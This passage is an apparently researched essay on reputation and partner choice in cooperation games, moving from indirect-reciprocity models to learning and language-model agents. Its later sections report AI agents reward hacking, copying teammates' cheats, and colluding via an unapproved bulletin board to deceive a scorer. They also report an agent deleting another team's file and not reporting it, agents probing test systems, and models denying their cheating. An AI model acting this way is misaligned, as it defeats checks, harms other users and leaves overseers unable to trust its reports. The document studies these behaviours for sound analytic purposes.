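Public ratings remove disagreement because everyone shares one opinion of each agent. The theory of public ratings is also the most developed. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies all the rules that are evolutionarily stable with public ratings and various kinds of error, though it calls shared opinions a strong idealization.

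If whoever produces the rating makes a mistake about an agent, everybody treats that agent badly. The rater may also have its own interests, like the platform that earns commission in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model. For ethics-based trust, the most serious problem is that everyone has to accept the rater's moral theory. An environmental fund and a fund that approves of nuclear power would both have to act on the same verdict about a broker that trades EDF.

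Mistaken ratings could do more damage when agents cooperate in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) identifies 128 assessment rules that can stabilize cooperation in a game where several players contribute to a common good. Under all of them, a good player should contribute if everyone else in the group is good, but not if exactly one is bad. If each good player had a 10% chance of being wrongly rated bad, at least one of a player's two good partners would be rated bad 19% of the time.

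Ratings can also be missing. Kim and Murase (2025) warn in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* that gaps in information can undermine cooperation, for example when observers see only some of a donor's actions.

#### Gossip

Gossip can bring private opinions closer together without a central rater. Murase and Hilbe analyze a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which agents repeatedly meet in random pairs and one copies the other's opinion of a third agent. Opinions are independent when there is no gossip and equivalent to a public rating when gossip is unlimited.

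Murase and Hilbe measure agreement between judges by the chance that one judge thinks an agent good, given that another does. If 80% of opinions are good and judges form them independently, this chance is also 80%, and two judges disagree about an agent 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If gossip raises the chance to 90% while the share of good opinions stays the same, disagreement falls to 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%.

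Copying an opinion doesn't make it more accurate. In this model, gossip leaves the average share of good opinions about an agent unchanged, so a false rumor is as likely to spread as the truth. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) discusses an extreme version, in which one observer watches each interaction and everyone adopts that observer's verdict. Agents then agree completely, but they also share any mistake the observer makes. Gossip also passes on moral verdicts without the theories behind them.

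Being selective about whom to listen to may help. A University of Zurich page summarizes a 2024 study by Cavaliere and colleagues. Relying mainly on private information reduced polarization and kept defectors out, but it also limited cooperation. Agents formed stable, cooperative populations only when they focused on friends and followed their own past experience or their friends' recommendations.

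#### Taking the donor's point of view

Dan could have avoided condemning Ann by asking what she thought of Bob. He could have kept his good opinion of Bob while accepting that Ann believed she was refusing a bad agent. Radzvilavicius and colleagues call this empathy. They give each judge a probability *E* of using the donor's (Ann's) opinion of the recipient (Bob) instead of their own. When *E* is 1, strategies evolve as they do with public ratings, although judges still disagree about some agents.

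In simulated populations of 100 agents that could copy one another's strategies, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation of the four rules when empathy was high. Without empathy, Scoring did best because it is the only rule that doesn't depend on the recipient's standing. A designer therefore needs to choose the assessment rule and the degree of empathy together.

Empathy can also spread by imitation. Under Stern Judging, a population that starts with enough empathy becomes highly empathetic, but one that starts with too little loses it, and defectors take over. Under Simple Standing, empathy disappears in the long run.

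Empathy requires the judge to know what the donor thought of the recipient, and in the model the judge always knows. A real donor could selfishly refuse to help a good recipient and then claim to have thought the recipient was bad. A judge could require the donor to record its opinions before the donor learns who will ask for help, much as a judge can hold an agent to the moral theory it has declared. But the donor could still record low opinions of everyone as an excuse to help nobody.

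#### Tolerance of occasional bad acts

Michel-Mata and colleagues have each judge watch several of an agent's actions and consider the agent good if enough of them were good. Their simplest successful method is "look twice, forgive once", in which one good action out of two is enough. If each action has a 90% chance of looking good, the judge approves of the agent 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time. A judge who required both actions to be good would approve only 0.9² = 81% of the time. Looking twice without forgiving is therefore worse than looking once, because it gives the judge more chances to see an isolated bad act.

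With *b* at 5, *c* at 1 and both error rates at 2%, this method was stable against defectors and unconditional cooperators under Scoring and Stern Judging, with a cooperation rate above 99.8%. That figure presumably excludes the 2% of attempts to help that fail by accident. The method also worked when some agents used Scoring, others used Stern Judging, and none could change rules. In populations that settled on watching two actions, more than 97.5% of interactions were cooperative. The two rules agree about how to treat good agents, and observing a second action often resolves the remaining disagreements.

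More information does not always help the agent that uses it. When agents could choose how many actions to watch, they usually settled on the smallest number available above one, even though watching more carried no penalty. Agents that watch more actions are more likely to judge others favorably, so agents that watch fewer can occasionally refuse to help them and still keep a good reputation.

Opportunists can exploit tolerance in the same way. If nobody makes mistakes, an agent that randomly does wrong a quarter of the time still gets a good opinion 94% of the time. Every refusal in the donation game does equal harm, so the model doesn't test whether a judge should forgive a broker that steals a client's savings after one honest trade. Tolerance also can't start cooperation from nothing, since under Stern Judging a few agents that look at two actions and forgive one bad one can't take over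 a population of defectors.

This may explain why *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) reports different results with another form of tolerance. In its simulations, judges keep a score from −5 to 5 for each agent, adding a point for a good action and subtracting one for a bad action, and consider the agent good if its score is high enough. Consistent Standing and Staying prevailed more than 80% of the time, and their cooperation rates stayed around 85% even when judges misread 10% of actions. Stern Judging and Simple Standing still lost to defectors. A population in these simulations can slip into general defection, and a rule that can't recover from it does badly even if it works well among its own followers.

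Forgiving at random does not have the same benefits. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examines agents that sometimes approve of a bad action or help an agent they consider bad. If one judge happens to forgive a defector and another doesn't, they now disagree, and the defector gets help it hasn't earned. In most cases, this generosity reduced cooperation or made no difference. Tolerance works better when it depends on evidence that judges are likely to agree about, such as an agent's usual behavior.

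### From assessment rules to moral theories

An assessment rule is much simpler than a moral theory. Each of the four rules in the table consists of four verdicts, all about one kind of act, while a moral theory can apply to any action. The donation game cannot represent a dispute about nuclear power, or a broker that serves its client well while harming others.

Experiments with mixed rules, such as those of Michel-Mata and colleagues, probably underestimate how much agents with different moral theories would disagree. All four rules approve of helping good agents, so their followers agree about the most common case. Robin Hood and Friar Tuck lack this common ground, because they disagree about whether robbing a rich man is wrong.

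The models do represent whether a judge holds agents responsible for their choice of partners, which is an important feature of a moral theory. The traders in Cointe and colleagues' simulated market have no moral rules about whom to deal with. Two judges who disagree about EDF therefore disagree about every trader that trades in EDF, but their disagreement goes no further. If a designer adds a rule against doing business with immoral traders, each judge will also condemn the partners of the traders it condemns, as under Stern Judging and Shunning. A disagreement about a few companies could then spread through the whole market.

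A designer who wants such a rule could limit it to agents that knowingly deal with wrongdoers. The judge would then have to consider what the agent believed about its partner, as an empathetic judge does. The rule could also lower an agent's image only after repeated dealings, which would make the judge more tolerant.

### Refusing a partner and choosing one

In nearly all these models, agents meet at random and decide only whether to help the partner they are given. A donor who refuses Bob can't help someone else instead. Kessinger and colleagues let agents meet members of their own group more often, but at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also pairs its learning agents at random.

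Partner selection could reduce the harm from disagreement. In the donation game, Bob gets nothing if Ann wrongly refuses him, but in a market he could look for a client who thinks well of him. He would lose less from each mistaken opinion if enough clients disagreed with Ann. The market might then divide into groups whose members deal only with each other, as populations can under Stern Judging.

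Refusals would also be harder to judge. When Ann turns Bob away in the donation game, Dan knows that she could have helped him. When a client picks one broker out of ten, it passes over the other nine, perhaps because of their prices and not their conduct. Judges that counted each of these as a refusal would condemn clients for choosing on price. If judges ignored such choices, they would have fewer refusals to disagree about, but agents could refuse good partners without a reason and keep their standing.

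## Learning agents and language-model agents that choose partners

Models of indirect reciprocity usually pair agents at random, but researchers have also built agents that choose their own partners. Some learn from rewards, and others are language models that follow instructions. In several experiments, the agents also have different moral dispositions.

### Selfish learners that see one another's last moves

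In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that bring higher rewards. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested whether selfish learners would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they could choose their partners. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets nothing.

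In each episode, every agent sees every other agent's last move, picks one of those agents and plays a round with it. The agent it picks can't refuse. Each agent has two small neural networks, one for picking partners and one for playing, and both learn only from the points the agent earns in the game.

When Anastassacos and colleagues paired the agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first. By about episode 2,500 they had become better at finding partners that had just cooperated, but they exploited these partners. From about episode 5,000, agents learned to defect against exploiters, and exploitation fell steeply. By episode 10,000, 90% of the partners that agents chose had cooperated in their previous game, and after episode 15,000 most games ended in mutual cooperation. The results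 come from 14 runs.

Partner choice makes defection less attractive. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 3, but other agents are more likely to pick an agent that has just cooperated. Each additional game with a cooperator is worth at least 3 points. An agent therefore scores higher by cooperating if it gains more than one such game for every three times it gives up the extra point.

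However, an agent's last move does not show why the agent made it. Many agents learned tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. When one of them defected against a defector, it looked like a defector itself in the next episode, so others picked it less often. The Scoring rule in models of reputation has the same flaw, since it also marks down agents that defect against defectors. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most once tit-for-tat had spread, but they depended on the others to keep defectors in check.

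Agents picked a random partner 10% of the time and made a random move 5% of the time. More randomness took the population through the same phases faster but left it less cooperative at the end, and with too little, the population didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

Theoretical work supports part of this account. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves, for another learning method, that two partner-selection rules promote cooperation only if the agents vary in how cooperative they are. If they were all equally cooperative, no partner would be better than another. In the long run, the agents in this model mostly end up either always cooperating or always defecting, so partner selection does not guarantee a cooperative population.

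*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) lets learners use direct punishment as well as choose partners. Populations with both options ended up more cooperative than populations that could only punish, where cooperation rose for a while before free-riding increased. The learners with both options came to prefer cooperators and "just punishers", which presumably means agents that punish defectors and leave cooperators alone. This preference is closer to a moral assessment than a preference for partners whose last move was cooperative, because it depends on whom the other agent punished.

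### Agents with different moral rewards

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used the same payoffs and almost the same way of choosing partners, but gave the learners different moral dispositions. A selfish agent learns from the points it earns. Every other type learns from a moral reward calculated from what happens in the game. The table shows the rewards for seven of the nine types.

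| Type of agent | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian: maximizes the pair's total points | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Equality: wants equal payoffs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness: wants to cooperate with anyone | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian: minimizes the pair's total points | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
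| Inequality: wants unequal payoffs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggression: wants to defect against anyone | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The rewards of the other two types depend on the partner's previous move. A deontological agent loses 5 if it defects against a partner that cooperated in its last game, and gets 0 in every other case. A malicious deontological agent gains 5 for the same act.

We can tell from the table what some of the agents should learn. A utilitarian agent's reward is 2 higher when it cooperates, whatever its partner does. An equality agent gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other.

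Tennant and colleagues created nine populations of 16 agents. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the eight other types. They ran every population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

#### Who cooperated

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, at around 70%. Utilitarian agents took longer to learn to cooperate. Kind agents defected more and more at first, although their reward never favors defection. Cooperation settled at about 60% with a deontological majority and was lower with an equality majority. Populations with an anti-utilitarian majority cooperated least, because mutual defection gives a pair the lowest possible total payoff.

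Selfish agents mostly defected, but in the population with an equality majority they learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time. Equality agents also cooperated about 40% of the time there, and because they gain by matching their partners, selfish agents probably had less to gain by trying to exploit them. Utilitarian agents cooperated more than equality agents, but a utilitarian majority made selfish agents more cooperative only at first. By the second half of training, selfish agents in those populations cooperated about 10% of the time.

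#### Whom they chose and who lost out

Deontological agents learned to cooperate nearly all the time, yet a population with eight of them cooperated less than one with eight utilitarian agents. This was because the deontological agents mostly chose the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents as partners, which then defected against them.

Choosing defectors makes sense given the deontological agents' reward. A deontological agent can break its rule only by defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. It moves at random 5% of the time, and half of these moves are defections, so it defects by accident in 2.5% of games. With a penalty of 5 for breaking the rule, it loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game with cooperators and nothing with defectors. It also gets 0 points per game with a defector instead of 3 with a cooperator, but its reward doesn't include points.

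Deontological agents made up half of this population but received less than half of the selections. Even the anti-utilitarian agent avoided them and picked the aggressive agent, because a partner that always cooperates makes it hard to keep the total payoff low. When malicious deontological agents were the majority, the single deontological agent and the single kind agent were popular, since the malicious agents gain only by defecting against a partner that has just cooperated.

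Selfish agents often defected, but when they were in the majority, many other agents still picked them about as often as they picked anyone else. The selfish agents often picked utilitarian and inequality agents as well as deontological and kind ones. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian and inequality agents had learned to cooperate with defectors, which made them easy to exploit.

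Agents with prosocial rewards generally earned fewer points than selfish and antisocial agents, and deontological agents earned the fewest. Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well when the majority was deontological. The deontological agents in that population still did well by their own standard, so a researcher who looked only at moral rewards would have rated their choice of partners a success.

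#### Past moves instead of moral judgments

The agents in this experiment have moral theories, but they don't use them to judge each other. A chooser sees only whether each possible partner cooperated or defected in its last game. It doesn't see who the partner's opponent was or what that opponent had done before. A tit-for-tat player that had just retaliated against a defector would therefore look the same as the defector.

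The moral theory affects the choice only through rewards. If picking a certain kind of partner leads to a higher moral reward, the agent learns to pick that kind again. In Cointe and colleagues' model, by contrast, a judge applies its own rules and principles to what others have done. A deontological judge would condemn the aggressive agent for defecting against cooperators, because the judge's rule forbids it.

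This judgment would change the deontological learner's choices only if it also affected the reward. If a designer penalized the learner for choosing a partner that had broken the rule, a penalty of more than 0.125 per choice would make cooperators the better option, given the figures above. To apply this penalty fairly, the learner would need a longer record that shows whether the partner had defected against a cooperator or against another defector.

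### Language models with different dispositions

A designer can give a language model a moral disposition by describing it in words. In *Why Are We Moral?*, described earlier, the agents also form judgments about one another and remember them. One of the four types is a reciprocal agent that cares only for those who show similar moral concern. It has to assess others' morality as well as what they have done for it, so it is closer to an ethical judge than any of Tennant and colleagues' learners.

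The researchers point out that individual agents are following instructions. The universal agents' open invitations are therefore unsurprising. The selfish agents' reluctance to invite one another is more interesting, because a selfish disposition involves no reference to other agents' morals.

Models also behave differently without such instructions. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in social dilemmas with a moral setting, such as environmentally friendly production. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o consistently behaved morally in a game about contributing to a common pot. DeepSeek-R1 did so to a moderate extent, but in the prisoner's dilemma it defected regardless of what its opponent did. A partner that had seen it play only the first game would have expected too much cooperation from it in the second. Developers have since replaced these models, but partners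 of newer ones face the same problem of predicting conduct in one situation from conduct in another.

*Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) examines how language-model agents choose partners by personality when capability is held constant. The experiment is small, with about 500 model calls. Choosers with no particular personality mostly picked conscientious partners, while conscientious choosers mostly picked vigilant and open partners over other conscientious ones. In the human trust games, by contrast, people gave more money to partners who shared their moral views. Personality is not the same as morality, though, and a team may benefit from a mix of personalities, whereas a client does not benefit from a mix of honest and dishonest brokers.

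### Gossip among language models

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play the donation game over several generations. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues criticize this work for giving agents information about others' interactions from a central source and for fixing the game's length. If everyone knows which round is last, a selfish donor has no reason to help in it. Selfish donors then have no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

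Zhu and colleagues studied a game without a known end, in which agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice. A donor that helps loses *c* now and can hope to receive *b* in the next round. A payoff in the next round is worth γ times as much as one now, so helping can benefit the donor only if γ*b* is at least *c*. When *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, γ must be at least 0.2. Future donors also need to find out what the agent did. If actions stay private, selfish agents should always refuse to help, but Zhu and colleagues proved that public gossip can sustain cooperation under the same condition on γ as a full public record.

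However, if every donor ignores gossip, no agent gains by helping, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran experiments with eight language models. They instructed each agent to pursue its own long-term interest. After each interaction, a witness told the community what the donor had done and judged it in one of five tones, from approving to harshly critical.

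Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 36%, although neither stood to gain from it. Gossip consistently increased cooperation. Agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. They could also check gossip against their own experience, which limited the harm from false reports. Reasoning models helped when a good reputation would benefit them and refused when it would not, while chat models often helped in both cases.

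Replacing the messages with a simple good-or-bad signal did not work as well. This could be because the witnesses' judgments were useful, or because a message in ordinary language contains more facts than a one-word signal. The comparison does not show which made the difference.

This donation game pairs agents at random, so gossip affects whom an agent helps but not whom it meets. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) also notes that the models had already learned social reasoning during their original training. Their success shows that gossip can help agents that already understand reputation, but agents that start without this knowledge, like Tennant and colleagues' learners, might not discover how to use gossip.

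#### When a shared record spreads cheating

Agents can learn how to cheat from a record of other agents' cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

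| What agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, after hearing that work passing the visible tests would be accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 32% |

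The rows come from different experiments, so the 34% for rejected cheats does not show that rejection brought cheating back to its normal level. In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

For agents like these, a moral record that described each wrong in detail could do harm. A designer could show agents the verdict but not how the wrong was done, although Vaid's results don't show whether this would be enough. The results also suggest that an agent with a clean record may start to cheat after joining a team of cheats, so a client should consider an agent's partners as well as its past conduct.

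*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar case outside these experiments. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents can also use a channel for gossip about cheats to help one another cheat.

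### Public records of how AI models behave

Someone who wants to choose an AI agent by its conduct can now consult a few public records. The security company Gray Swan launched one of them, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026, with results from 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. A model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. The table combines scores from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

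| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the cheating harms third parties. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A performance record would show that the agent completed its task, as it would for the manipulating broker.

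The differences between the models at the top of the table are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between these models and the bottom two is much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

The developer's name is a poor substitute for a model's own record. Two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. A judge that scored a new model by the average of its developer's other models could be badly wrong. Models also rank differently on other kinds of conduct. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in what they read, so a client whose agent reads strangers' web pages might reasonably prefer one of them.

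The tracker works like a shared public rating, with one definition of cheating for everyone. It may leave out what clients with unusual moral theories care about, but most clients would probably agree that an agent should not delete another team's files. Gray Swan pays for these evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Most other public safety data comes from the developers themselves.

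A second kind of record comes from users. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want*, lists 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, collected from public posts. A language model classified about 43% of them as agents doing more than anyone asked, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking. It rated 121 incidents as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or irreversible.

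These reports describe real use, but nobody has verified them, and they don't record how often agents behave well. Suppose one agent gets 100 complaints in a million tasks and another gets 10 in ten thousand. The second agent's complaint rate is ten times as high, but a client that ranked agents by the number of complaints would avoid the better agent, which probably has more complaints because it is more popular.

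### Why conduct in tests may differ from conduct in use

A model's cheating rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions than under looser ones. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the system that ran the test.

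A client therefore can't compare rates from two tests unless the instructions were similar. The client's own instructions may matter as much as the choice of model, and the same model may behave worse for one client than for another.

Kouremetis also found that cheating distorts performance records. Under the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate of solving tasks without cheating. This gives clients a reason to keep a moral record even if they care only about results, because they need to know which successes are real. Clients in the broker example didn't have this reason, since the manipulator did fill every order.

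Agents may also respond to what they think a test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. In the evaluations, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

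The gap probably arises because models misidentify the purpose of the test. It was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. Test scores can therefore be too low as well as too high, so a client can't correct them by assuming that every agent behaves a little worse in use.

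Asking agents about their conduct is an unreliable alternative. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Developers have better evidence than outsiders do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke misconduct. Monitoring records what agents do in real use, but clients can use the results only if the developer publishes them and people trust them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week pilot in which the research organization's staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation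 and reward hacking. Transluce says the assessment should inform the public as well as the company.

For now, clients can use public records to avoid the models that cheat most. The records are less useful for choosing between two models with similar scores, or for predicting what a particular agent will do with its owner's instructions and tools.

### The comparison that is missing

Each of the main experiments with choosing or judging agents changes something different.

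| Study | What an agent knows about others | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Their last moves | Choosing partners and random pairing |
| Tennant and colleagues | Their last moves | Populations with different moral majorities |
| *Not Birds of a Feather* | Their personalities | Choosers with different personalities |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gossip about their conduct | Interactions with and without gossip |

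None of these studies compares how the same agents choose partners with and without moral assessment. Tennant and colleagues' software would be a good place to start, because it already includes agents with different moral theories and lets them choose partners. One group of learners would see only whether possible partners had cooperated. Another would see a verdict on each possible partner's last move, based on the learner's own moral theory.

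A third group is necessary because a verdict can reveal more than the partner's last move. If an agent condemns partners for defecting against cooperators, its verdict contains information about the partner's previous opponent. The third group would see that information but not the verdict. If it did as well as the group with verdicts, the extra information would explain the improvement. If the group with verdicts did better, the verdicts would probably have made the facts easier to learn from, since the learner could in principle have worked out the same verdicts.

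A researcher could ask a language model to choose among several brokers based on their histories, then give the same model the same histories but have it first judge each broker's conduct by a stated moral theory. The histories would have to include harm to third parties. The brokers would then have to handle orders in the simulation to show whether judging their conduct first gets the client a better partner.
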